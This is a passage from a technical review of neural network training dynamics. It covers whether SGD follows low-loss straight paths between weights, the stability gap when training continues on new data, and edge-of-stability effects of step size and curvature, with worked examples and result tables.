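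A positive cosine is weaker evidence of good guidance than it may seem, because the displacement to the endpoint is the sum of the steps. If 10,000 equally long steps were all at right angles to one another, each would still have a cosine of 0.01 with their sum. In such a walk, however, the cosine with the remaining displacement would rise as fewer steps remained, whereas the ResNet-18 values stayed fairly stable after the first epoch. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also advise caution because the endpoint depends on the run.

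The loss can rise even as the weights move closer to the endpoint. In the quadratic example, one step of 0.021 reduces the distance to the minimum from 1.005 to 0.985 but raises the loss. *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-Convex Path* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports something similar for three image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The distance to the final weights shrank from epoch to epoch while the training loss fluctuated.

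### Gradient flow cannot raise its own loss

Leaving the straight path is not the same as crossing a high-loss region. The difference is clearest for gradient flow, the idealized limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

By the chain rule, the loss then changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L(θ) · dθ/dt = −‖∇L(θ)‖² ≤ 0

Wherever the loss is smooth, gradient flow never raises the loss it is minimizing, whatever the shape of the surface. In the quadratic example, it follows the curve x = 0.1y¹⁰⁰, which moves quickly towards the y axis and then runs along it. The loss falls throughout, even though the path is far from straight.

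*Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow* (2019) constructs a loss with d weights for which gradient flow travels at least √d/(6 log d) times the straight-line distance to the nearest minimum, or roughly ten times that distance for a million weights. The loss also falls all along the straight line, because each weight's contribution shrinks as the weight approaches zero.

In linear networks, gradient descent may follow a valley floor. In *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) describe a structure they call the critical thalweg, after the geographers' term for the line of lowest points along a valley. It contains every point where the gradient is zero, and the loss keeps falling along it to the global minimum. In their experiments, gradient descent appeared to move towards the thalweg.

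If a trajectory starts at low loss and later reaches high loss, then at least one assumption behind the gradient-flow argument must fail. There are several ways this can happen:

- Real steps have a finite length. A step of size η along −g changes the loss by about −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg, and the second term can outweigh the first. For the step of 0.021 above, the two terms are −2.121 and 2.205, which gives the rise of 0.084.
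- SGD steps against a batch gradient, which may point uphill on the full training loss. Near a minimum the full gradient almost vanishes, but the batch gradients usually do not.
- Momentum adds past gradients to the current one, so the weights can keep moving after the slope has changed direction and climb the far side of a valley.
- Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight. Without momentum and with infinitely small steps, this would still lower the loss, because every weight would move against its own gradient. With finite steps, rescaling can turn a small gradient into a large move.
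- The researcher may plot a different loss from the one the optimizer descends, such as the test loss or the loss on only part of the training data.

### A bound on the old loss

The last possibility matters when a trained network receives new data and continues training on everything. Write the combined loss as F = L_old + L_new, where neither part can be negative. Gradient flow on F never raises F, so at every later time t

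L_old(t) = F(t) − L_new(t) ≤ F(0) = L_old(0) + L_new(0)

The old loss can therefore rise under gradient flow, but by no more than the new loss has fallen, and never above the initial total.

Such a rise can occur even when a straight path would avoid it, as a small example shows. Let L_old = 50x² and L_new = ½(10x + y)², and start at (0, 1), where the old loss is 0 and the new loss is 0.5. Along the straight path to (0, 0), the old loss stays at 0 and the new loss falls steadily. Gradient flow on the sum first moves x to about −0.05, because this lowers the new loss quickly, and the old loss rises to about 0.12. As y slowly shrinks, x and the old loss both return to 0. The rise occurs without noise, momentum or oversized steps, and it stays well below the limit of 0.5.

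The higher the new loss starts, the more the bound allows the old loss to rise. If the old loss is 0.05 and the new loss is 4, the old loss could reach 4.05, well above the 2.3 of an untrained ten-class network. The share of new examples also matters. If the combined loss is an average over examples and only a tenth of them are new, the old loss can rise by at most 4/9, or about 0.44.

We can use this bound to test explanations of the stability gap, the temporary drop in performance on old data. If the loss on old data rises above the bound, gradient flow on the combined loss cannot fully explain the gap. Competition between the two losses may be enough to explain a smaller rise. If the combined loss is already low at the start, exact gradient flow cannot cross a high-loss region.

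### A falling line that SGD did not follow

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) studied straight paths before the work on linear mode connectivity, in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*. They trained seven kinds of model, including image classifiers and a language model, and measured the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. In most cases the loss fell smoothly, in a nearly convex curve.

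There were exceptions. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had a low barrier near its initialization. The line for a generative model contained a second, high-error minimum, which SGD had passed at a distance.

They concluded that one coarse search along the line could do much of the training "if we knew the correct direction". But they knew the direction only because SGD had already found the solution by another route, so the path's existence does not mean that SGD could have found it beforehand.

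To measure how far SGD deviated from the line, Goodfellow and colleagues split its position at each point in training into a part along the line and a remainder at right angles to it. For a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, the part along the line accounted for at least two thirds of the norm of the weight vector throughout training on MNIST. A plot of the two parts forms a smooth arc. They warn against interpreting its shape because a random walk in many dimensions forms the same arc, so only the size of the remainder is informative.

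Goodfellow and colleagues then examined the loss between SGD's actual positions and the straight line to the solution. For most networks, they found no obstacle. For a maxout network trained on adversarial examples (images altered to cause mistakes), a low but very steep obstacle confined SGD to a narrow canyon and kept it away from the line, even though the loss fell smoothly along that line. They thought that uneven curvature and gradient noise were generally more likely to slow training than local minima were.

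### Good sparse solutions that training missed

In the 2014 experiments, SGD reached the solution at the end of the straight path. In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) found straight paths along which the loss decreased, leading to solutions that training from the same starting point did not reach.

One study examined sparse ResNet-50s, in which most weights are fixed at zero, on ImageNet. The researchers first produced a good sparse network by gradually removing weights from a dense one during training. They then trained networks that had its final pattern of remaining weights from the beginning. Some started from the dense network's initial values and others from new random values. Both kinds ended up clearly less accurate than the pruned network.

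Yet the training loss fell steadily along the straight line from either sparse initialization to the pruned solution. It also fell along the line from the original dense initialization, but it stayed almost flat for a long way before dropping sharply. In ordinary training, the loss falls fastest at the beginning. The line was therefore not the direction of steepest descent from the dense initialization.

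After sparse training, the straight line from the inferior solution to the pruned one crossed a barrier as high as the loss of a randomly initialized network. Evci and colleagues then searched for curved paths along which the loss would fall. They found none when they kept the removed weights at zero, but when they let those weights change, they consistently found curves with much lower loss.

A sparse path may still exist, because the failed searches covered only two simple families of curves. But the result does show that an optimizer can miss an available path in a full-sized network. At the start of sparse training, there was a path to the good solution along which the loss fell, but the optimizer followed the local gradient elsewhere and ended up where that solution was much harder to reach. The pruned network had reached it through dense training, which let it move in directions unavailable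 to the sparse networks.

### When falling lines appear

In both studies, the lines started at an initialization rather than a minimum. An untrained classifier does little better than guessing, so its loss can fall a lot, and most changes toward a trained network don't raise it much. On a line that starts at a trained network, the loss is already low, so changes are more likely to raise it.

In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) measured loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights. On MNIST, he reproduced the smooth descent reported in 2014. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the test loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the loss did not fall at any of the 100 points he tested until the very end.

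He then drew lines from later points in training to the final weights. VGG-16 and ResNet-20 had barriers on these lines from about step 16 of 62,560, and ResNet-50 had them from about step 256 of 112,590. The barriers disappeared after roughly 8,000 steps for VGG-16, 2,000 for ResNet-20 and 50,000 for ResNet-50. SGD reached the final weights despite the barriers on the straight lines to them.

For ResNet-20, the barrier between the network and its final weights disappeared at about the same step from which siblings were stable. But VGG-16 siblings were stable from step 1,000, when that barrier was still present. Two siblings can therefore end up linearly connected to each other even when their parent is not linearly connected to either of them.

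*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas, Bae and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual name, monotonic linear interpolation, for a training loss that never rises on the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final weights. This property was common with SGD at small learning rates, but large learning rates, Adam and batch normalization often broke it. The loss rose somewhere on the line for 71% of small classifiers trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with SGD at a learning rate of 1.0. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, such rises were 3.2 times as common in networks trained with Adam as in those trained with SGD. Networks without the property still trained without much difficulty.

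Lucas and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for squared-error loss to fall along the whole line. As the weights move along the line, the network's outputs trace a curve that ends at the target. If the direction of this curve turns by less than 90° in total, the loss must fall all the way. In their experiments, networks whose weights had moved further from initialization tended to have output curves that turned more, and their loss was more likely to rise somewhere along the line.

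How far the weights move during training does not explain every case. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three fixed learning rates. The test loss fell steadily along the line from the initial to the final weights at rates of 0.1 and 0.001 but not at 0.01, even though the weights move furthest at the highest rate. The 0.01 rate also gave the best test accuracy. The loss fell steadily both after pretraining on ImageNet, which improved accuracy, and when training on fewer images, which reduced it, so a steady fall was a poor guide to the quality of the solution.

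Part of that shape arises because interpolation shrinks the signal from the input more than the biases of the output layer, which are constants added to each class's score. Wang and colleagues showed that, in a network with r layers and small initial weights, moving a fraction α along the line scales the signal by about αʳ but the output biases by α. Halfway along the line for a ten-layer network, the signal is at about 0.1% of its final strength and the biases are at 50%. The network then assigns almost every image to the class with the largest bias, so its error stays at the level of guessing. This long plateau reflects depth and biases, and does not necessarily mean that the network was hard to train.

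The loss still falls steadily along the straight line in some newer settings. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) tested networks that learn to solve differential equations, using two loss functions and initial weights up to five times the default size, and found this pattern in all 60 runs.

However, such a line is weak evidence about the route of a particular run. Lucas and colleagues drew lines to the same trained network from unrelated random initializations, and the loss fell along those lines too, even though SGD had never started from any of those points.

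## When new data arrive: SGD leaves a straight path that was available

Researchers often continue training a network when they obtain new data. This run starts from a good solution, so the straight path from start to end joins two trained networks. Comparing the loss along this path with the loss along SGD's trajectory shows whether SGD had to pass through a high-loss region.

### A straight path to the joint solution

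A network trained on one task and then another usually loses much of its performance on the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on both tasks together avoids it. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020), Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues compared the two procedures from the same starting point, a network already trained on task 1. They trained one copy of it on task 2 alone and another on both tasks. We call the first result the sequential solution and the second the joint solution.

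They repeated this over sequences of five tasks. In rotated MNIST, each task turned the digits by a further 22.5°, and the network was a small MLP. In split CIFAR-100, each task introduced five new classes, and the network was a narrow ResNet-18.

On both benchmarks, the task 1 loss stayed low along the straight path from the task 1 solution to the joint solution, but rose along the path to the sequential solution. The task 2 loss also stayed low along the straight path between the sequential and joint solutions. Distance between the networks did not explain this pattern. After five tasks, the joint solution was further from the task 1 solution than the sequential solution was, yet it performed much better on task 1.

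Curvature is a better explanation. Moving far from a minimum raises the loss only a little if the displacement avoids the Hessian eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated the 50 largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors at the task 1 solution for rotated MNIST. With five epochs of training per task, the displacement from there to the sequential solution overlapped with the top eigenvectors, while the displacement to the joint solution was nearly perpendicular to all 50.

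After 20 epochs of training per task, both displacements had little component along the steep eigenvectors, but the sequential copy still forgot task 1. Low curvature at the starting point is therefore not enough to keep the loss low, because the loss can curve upward further along the line, where a quadratic approximation made at the start no longer holds.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also looked for conditions that break the connection. When they trained the joint solution from different random initial weights, a barrier separated it from the task 1 solution on CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST. The MNIST result fits the earlier finding that LeNet siblings are connected even when they share only their initial weights.

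The tasks also need to share some structure. The team used MNIST as task 1 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, as task 2. The sequential and joint solutions became less connected as the team added noise to the clothing images or gave more of them random labels. When they left some task 1 classes out of the joint training, the task 1 loss rose along the path to the joint solution. This result is less informative, because a network that stops training on a class is likely to forget it, which raises the loss at that end of the path.

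These experiments compare only the endpoints of training. In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) also examined the trajectory. They used SGD without momentum and trained with replay, which stores a small sample of old examples and mixes them into the new batches. Each batch had ten new images and ten stored ones.

Across 100 runs on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the average task 1 test loss rose steadily along the straight path from the task 1 solution to the replay solution. None of the runs had a point on the path where the loss was higher than at both endpoints.

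Verwimp and colleagues then projected the trajectory onto the plane through the task 1 solution, the replay solution and a network trained on task 2 without replay. SGD first took large steps towards the network trained without replay, then turned and took smaller steps along a contour of high loss on the stored examples. This is good evidence that SGD did not move straight towards its endpoint, but weaker evidence about the loss, because a projection keeps only two directions and the loss at the projected point may differ from the loss of the actual network.

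### The stability gap

Researchers usually tested such networks only after each task was complete, which misses any temporary drop in accuracy. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step instead. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began, then recovered partly or fully. They named this the stability gap, and found it with replay and with methods that penalize changes to important weights or to the network's outputs.

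De Lange and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell at its worst by averaging the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the network had learned it. For replay on Mini-ImageNet, divided into 20 tasks, this average was 0.5% when they tested after every step and 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 steps. The average accuracy at the end of training, 32.9%, does not show that the network had at some point lost almost all of its performance on the old tasks.

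The gap grew when the tasks were less alike. De Lange and colleagues trained networks on three versions of MNIST, each rotated by a fixed angle from the previous one. Increasing the angle from 10° to 80° reduced the final average accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, but reduced the average lowest accuracy from 94.3% to 69.2%.

One proposed explanation is that the gradients from the old and new examples are unbalanced at first. When training on task 1 has converged, the gradient on the old examples is close to zero, so the first steps on the new task depend almost entirely on the new examples, even if the batches also contain old ones. As these steps raise the loss on the old examples, the gradient on those examples grows and begins to push the loss back down.

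The earlier two-weight example, with L_old = 50x² and L_new = ½(10x + y)², behaves this way. Training starts at (0, 1), where the gradient of the old loss is zero, so the first step depends only on the new loss. When x reaches −0.05, the slopes of the old and new losses in x are about −5 and 5, so x nearly stops moving. The slopes cancel at x = −y/20, so x returns to 0 as y shrinks.

If this explanation is right, introducing the new examples gradually should make the drop smaller, because it weakens the new gradient at first. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that this kind of gradual change reduces the drop substantially. But we can't use the explanation to predict the drop's size. In gradient flow, the old loss can rise only as much as the new loss has fallen, so a rise larger than that would need another cause as well.

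### Complete access to the old data

Replay stores only a few old examples, and methods that penalize weight changes store none, so both only approximate the loss on everything the network has learned. Poor approximation was an obvious possible cause of the gap. If it were the full cause, the gap should disappear when the network can train on all the old data.

Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, tested this with joint training. One of their benchmarks split CIFAR-100 into five tasks that shared the same 20 broad categories but contained different classes from each. One task might contain sharks and another trout, both labeled "fish". At each switch, the network continued training on all the data from every task so far, with each task weighted equally in the loss. Accuracy on the first task still fell severely whenever a new task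 began.

Complete memory did improve the results. The table compares joint training with replay that stores up to 100 images per class. The lowest accuracy is the same average of worst moments that De Lange and colleagues used, and the final accuracy is an average over all tasks. All values are percentages.

| Benchmark | Replay, lowest | Replay, final | Joint, lowest | Joint, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
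| Rotated MNIST | 83.1 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-100, same categories | 33.2 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes | 12.4 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 32.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet, new classes | 8.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 28.1 |

The difference between the lowest and final accuracy is an unreliable measure of the gap, because later training can also raise accuracy. In a second set of experiments, Hess and colleagues made only one pass through each new task's data, used a lower learning rate, and found no clear stability gap on CIFAR-100 or Mini-ImageNet. Yet in joint training on CIFAR-100 with the same categories, accuracy rose from a low of 35.5% to a final 49.8%, a larger difference than in the table. The accuracy curves measured after every step are better evidence, and they show that joint training sometimes, but not always, produces a gap.

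Storing all the old data is not enough, partly because the gradient of the old loss is near zero at its minimum, whether it is computed on 100 stored images or the whole dataset. Storing more data makes the estimate of the old loss more accurate, but it cannot produce a strong gradient to oppose the new data's gradient before the weights have moved.

Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, also found stability gaps under joint training. Their benchmarks used MNIST, CIFAR and Mini-ImageNet, and they compared plain SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam. The gap is therefore not specific to any one of these optimizers.

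Hess et al. thought it unlikely that every path from the old solution to the joint one crosses a region of poor performance, because Mirzadeh et al. and Verwimp et al. had found low-loss straight paths in similar settings. But Hess et al. did not measure such a path between the endpoints of their own runs.

### One dataset in two halves

Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, made that measurement in a simpler setting, with no change of task. They divided the CIFAR-10 training images into two random halves and trained a ResNet-18 on the first half, typically for 100 epochs. They then added the second half and continued training on all 50,000 images. They did the same with CIFAR-100. The old and new images had the same classes and distribution, and differed only in that the network had already trained on the old ones.

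The optimizer was SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 64. Soon after the second half arrived, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 0.74, having been 0.89 before the switch. On CIFAR-100 it dropped to 0.38, having been 0.65. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger on CIFAR-100 because it had fewer images per class, about 250 in the first half, compared with 2,500 for CIFAR-10.

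Accuracy took roughly 3,500 to 4,500 steps to return consistently to its earlier level. With 50,000 images and batches of 64, an epoch has 782 steps, so the network needed about five passes through the full dataset to recover after more data of the same kind arrived.

Kamath and colleagues then interpolated between the weights at the switch and the weights at the end of the second phase. Test performance stayed good along the whole straight path, although the networks SGD visited early in the second phase performed much worse. According to the supplement to *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, the second phase lasted five epochs, or about 3,900 steps, and the team tested the path at intervals of 0.01 in α.

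For CIFAR-100, Kamath and colleagues also measured accuracy on each training batch just before and after its update. The updates improved accuracy on their own batches while test accuracy was falling. This suggests that the steps did not overshoot on the 64 images used to compute each gradient. The measurements do not show why the same steps harmed performance on other images, and the study offers no new explanation.

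The drops are in test accuracy, but SGD minimizes training loss. Test accuracy can fall while training loss also falls, so these results don't show that SGD raised the loss it was minimizing. They also can't show whether the rise in loss on the old training data stayed within the bound for gradient flow.

The gap also appeared with VGG-16 and with other splits of the data, and it was larger when the first part was smaller. Kamath and colleagues repeated two of the CIFAR-100 experiments with only the new images in the second phase to see how much access to the old images helped.

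| First part / second part | Data in second phase | Accuracy before | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | Old and new | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 50% / 50% | New only | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 75% / 25% | Old and new | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 75% / 25% | New only | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Keeping the old images reduced the drop from 45 to 27 percentage points in the first case and from 47 to 26 in the second. More than half of the drop remained in both cases, even with complete access to the old data.

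In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) had already found gaps without a change in the data distribution. They divided each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet into ten parts with equal numbers of images from each class, and trained a network on one part at a time. With ordinary SGD, test accuracy fell suddenly at the start of each new part on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They saw no systematic drops on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to noise in the accuracy curve. When they added replay with a small memory, the drops appeared on all three datasets.

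These networks did not have full access to old data, so the experiment does not isolate the optimizer as well as joint training does. But it suggests why familiar and unfamiliar images from the same distribution can have such different effects. In a related experiment with 50 parts, the network reached 100% accuracy on each part by the end of training on it, but that accuracy quickly fell to the test-set level as training moved on to later parts. Lee and Storkey propose that fitting each part so closely leads to high losses on the next one, which produce large updates that erase earlier learning. They did not test this causal sequence directly.

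### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, and its return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the gap and the straight path also appear in this setting. They ran four algorithms with 50 random seeds each. DQN and discrete SAC learned to balance a pole on a cart by choosing between fixed actions. DDPG and SAC learned a similar balancing task with a continuous range of forces.

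Each agent learned three tasks with the same physics and rewards. In each task, the agent received the four numbers that describe the state of the cart and pole after a different orthogonal transformation had mixed them. Orthogonal transformations preserve distances and angles, so no information was lost. The agent also received a label for the current task. Because the tasks differ only in how the state is presented, any drop in performance on an old task comes from learning a new presentation of the same problem.

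When a new task began, the agent kept practising all the earlier ones, and each update used equal amounts of experience from every task. Pusch and colleagues tested the agents every 15 environment steps early in each task. For all four algorithms, return on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one task switch, then recovered partly or fully. The drops also occurred in control experiments that kept the optimizer's state and the stored experience across switches.

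For SAC and discrete SAC, the average task 1 return along the straight paths between successive checkpoints stayed close to the returns at the checkpoints, even though the return fell markedly during training. For DQN and DDPG, the return also fell markedly along the straight paths. The average drop was larger during training than along the straight path for every algorithm except DQN.

The type of balancing problem cannot explain this difference, because each problem had one algorithm with good paths and one without. A lower learning rate does not explain it either, because SAC and DDPG used the same rate, and discrete SAC used a rate ten times as high as DQN's. Something else about the algorithms must affect whether the straight path is good, but the study does not identify it.

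All four algorithms used Adam, so the results extend the evidence beyond SGD. Unlike in the image experiments, an agent's actions determine which new experience it collects, so its training loss function changes as it learns, even when no new task arrives. The experiment shows that a straight path with good return can exist alongside a stability gap, but it does not compare two routes across one fixed loss surface.

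### What the good straight path establishes

In the image experiments and the SAC results, the straight path between the starting and final weights avoids bad networks, so the drop cannot be explained by a lack of good paths. For DQN, the straight path was no better than the trajectory, though a good curved path may still exist.

It is harder to conclude that SGD could have taken the straight path. As with the lines that Goodfellow and colleagues studied, the path could be drawn only after SGD had reached the endpoint. At the switch, the endpoint still depended on thousands of future batches, and an optimizer that avoided the drop might finish somewhere else. The detour may even have helped SGD find a good final network. An optimizer that avoids the drop and finishes with equal accuracy would be stronger evidence that the detour is unnecessary.

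On the image datasets, the second phase also ended early, after about 3,900 steps, when test accuracy was only just becoming consistently better than before the switch. A good path to that network does not guarantee a good path to one trained for much longer.

In these comparisons, the horizontal axis for the straight path is the fraction of the distance between two sets of weights, while the axis for the trajectory is the number of training steps. SGD may cover much of the distance in a few large steps, so step 390 of 3,900 need not correspond to α = 0.1. Pusch and colleagues match the two scales linearly only to display them together, so comparing the curves at the same horizontal position has no clear meaning.

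However, the lowest value on each curve does not depend on the horizontal scale. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 0.38 along the trajectory but stayed good along the whole straight path, so the contrast remains. Errors in the interpolated networks' batch normalization statistics are also unlikely to explain the contrast, because such errors usually lower accuracy on a straight path, and here the straight path was better than the trajectory.

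Pusch and colleagues report curves averaged over runs. If the runs reach their lowest returns at different times, averaging makes the drop look shallower than it was in a typical run. This affects both the training curves and the straight paths, so a nearly flat average does not guarantee that all 50 paths were flat.

A low-loss straight path may also be less remarkable if its endpoints are close together. SGD could move away from the starting point and then return near it, in which case the smoothness of the loss alone would keep the barrier between them low. A better route than SGD's would still have existed, but it would be a poor guide to how an optimizer should learn something that requires a larger change in the weights.

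The results therefore indicate that a low-loss straight path and a damaging SGD trajectory can join the same two networks, even when all the old data are available and their distribution hasn't changed. It remains unclear whether SGD could have identified the straight path when the new data arrived.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers or networks with two hidden layers, but there is evidence of a similar drop in language models. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion weights on medical text. Accuracy on medical questions fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and improved. They found the same pattern on common-sense questions when they trained a model with 410 million weights on general web text.

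Guo and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on medical articles from Wikipedia. It fell steadily while accuracy on medical questions dropped and then recovered, so the drop in accuracy does not imply that training crossed a high-loss region for that text. In the main experiments, they also trained on new corpora instead of all the old and new data together, and did not compare the trajectory with a straight path.

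*Analyzing and Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting in Parameter Efficient Tuning* (2024) examines language models that learned a sequence of tasks through LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Some points on the straight line between the weights reached after successive tasks had better average performance on the old and new tasks than either endpoint. Training had therefore ended at a worse compromise between the tasks than was available on the line.

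*Diffract* (2026) studies models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. Copies of the same pretrained model were trained further on different kinds of data, such as mathematics, general text, code and instructions, and new models were made by interpolating between the copies' weights. When pretraining had lasted 20 billion tokens, the interpolated models performed worse than a linear interpolation of the copies' scores. They performed about as well as that interpolation after 400 billion tokens and better after 4 trillion, most clearly at the 7-billion size. Interpolated 13-billion models, pretrained on 5 trillion tokens, also did better.

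This trend contrasts with the earlier BERT and OLMo experiments, in which longer pretraining made fine-tuned models harder to connect. The studies used different tasks and measures, so neither result shows how pretraining affects straight paths in general. Although the straight path in *Diffract* was good, the interpolated models along it were worse than models trained directly on a mixture of the two kinds of data.

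These lines connect copies trained on different data, not the start and end of a single run. A comparable test of the detour in a large language model would be to continue training it on all the old and new data, evaluate it every few steps, and then measure the loss along the straight path between its initial and final weights.

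## Step size, curvature and optimizer state as causes of the detour

When training continues on new data, the loss surface changes but the learning rate often stays the same. If the new surface curves more, steps that used to lower the loss may overshoot. Researchers have also attributed the detour to momentum, Adam's stored averages, the output layer and the large gradients from unfamiliar examples.

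### When a step is too long for the curvature

In the earlier quadratic example, gradient descent became unstable when the step size exceeded 2 divided by the sharpness. The same limit applies to any quadratic loss with a minimum. At a distance x from the minimum along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the gradient is λx, so a gradient step gives

x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

For positive λ, |x| shrinks when 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1, which requires a learning rate η below 2/λ. If η is between 1/λ and 2/λ, each step crosses the minimum but lands closer to it. Above 2/λ, each step lands further away. As η increases, the direction with the largest eigenvalue becomes unstable first, so gradient descent is stable only if that eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness must be below 200.

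Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives an exact rule for any smooth loss. If a full-batch gradient step has length ‖d‖, the loss changes by

−½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

Here r is the average curvature along the step, weighted toward the start. The loss rises only if r is greater than 2/η. For SGD without momentum, the same rule applies to the loss on the current batch. A step can stay within this limit on its own batch and still raise the loss on other examples.

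### The edge of stability

As Litman recounts, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent often reaches this limit and continues to train successfully. At a fixed learning rate η, the sharpness climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there. The loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. In Litman's experiment with a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a learning rate of 0.5, the sharpness levelled off near 4, which is 2/η.

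Litman explains the rise in curvature by adding up the loss changes over a whole run. The sum of ‖d‖²(2/η − r) over all steps equals twice the total fall in loss, where d is the step, η is the learning rate and r is the average curvature along the step. Because the total fall is limited, a run that keeps taking sizeable steps must have an average curvature close to 2/η along them. A run whose steps soon become tiny can finish with curvature far below 2/η, so the argument does not show that every network reaches that value.

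### How a growing oscillation stops itself

A quadratic model predicts that the weights will swing ever more widely once the sharpness passes 2/η. In a real network, the swings can move the weights to a region with lower curvature, where they die down. This effect is self-stabilization. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, illustrate it with a loss of two weights:

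L(x, y) = e^(−x)y²

The loss is zero wherever y = 0, so the x axis is a valley floor. The curvature across the valley is 2e^(−x), which means that the valley widens as x grows. Gradient descent gives

x ← x + ηe^(−x)y²

y ← (1 − 2ηe^(−x))y

While 2e^(−x) is above 2/η, y changes sign at every step and grows. But the first equation moves x forward by an amount proportional to y², so larger swings carry the weights faster towards the wide part of the valley. With η = 1, the limit on the curvature is 2. Starting from (−0.5, 0.1), the run goes as follows:

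| Steps taken | x | y | Curvature across the valley | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 3.30 | 0.016 |
| 1 | −0.48 | −0.23 | 3.24 | 0.086 |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.52 | 2.98 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −1.02 | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 1.44 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.0015 |

Along the trajectory, the loss rises more than sixtyfold and then falls to a tenth of its starting value. On the straight line from the first point to the last, the loss falls all the way and never exceeds 0.016. A step that is too long for the curvature can therefore send the trajectory through high loss even when the straight path has low loss, without any noise, momentum or new data.

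With η = 0.1, the curvature limit is 20 and the loss falls at every step. The weights settle near (−0.5, 0), where the curvature is still about 3.3. The shorter steps avoid the rise in loss but lead to a different, sharper solution.

In this example, only the swings move x forward. In the classification problems that Tarmoun and colleagues analyse, the loss also slopes downward along the valley, which adds to the movement. They prove convergence for linear classifiers on symmetric, linearly separable data. Their proof does not cover deep networks, so it cannot guarantee that one will recover after an arbitrary change of data.

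### What changes with random batches

With SGD, the sharpness usually settles below 2/η, and it settles lower when the batches are smaller. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend an account of self-stabilization by Damian and colleagues to explain this. Let z be the displacement along the steepest direction and s the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, their model is

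z ← −(1 + ηs)z − ηζ

s ← s + η(α − ½βz²)

Here ζ is the batch noise in the steepest direction, α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the strength of the stabilizing effect. Without noise, z grows while s is positive, and once ½βz² exceeds α, the sharpness falls again.

Noise adds to the swings at every step. To keep them from growing, s must be negative on average, so that the factor 1 + ηs shrinks each swing a little. If σ² is the variance of ζ, the two effects balance when the sharpness is about

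2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

Smaller batches have a larger σ² and therefore lead to lower sharpness. Liao and colleagues report that this prediction agreed with measurements on MLPs, convolutional networks and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Batch sharpness, the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, does reach 2/η.

Differences in curvature between batches can lower the limit too. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, derive a general condition, which is simple for a single weight. If the curvature varies from batch to batch with mean λ and variance v, the average squared distance from the minimum stays bounded only when

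η < 2λ/(λ² + v)

If the curvature is the same for every minibatch, the largest stable step size is the usual 2/λ. If the standard deviation of the curvature across minibatches equals its mean, the limit is half that. So even a careful measurement of the sharpness is not enough to show whether SGD is stable.

### The edge in language-model pretraining

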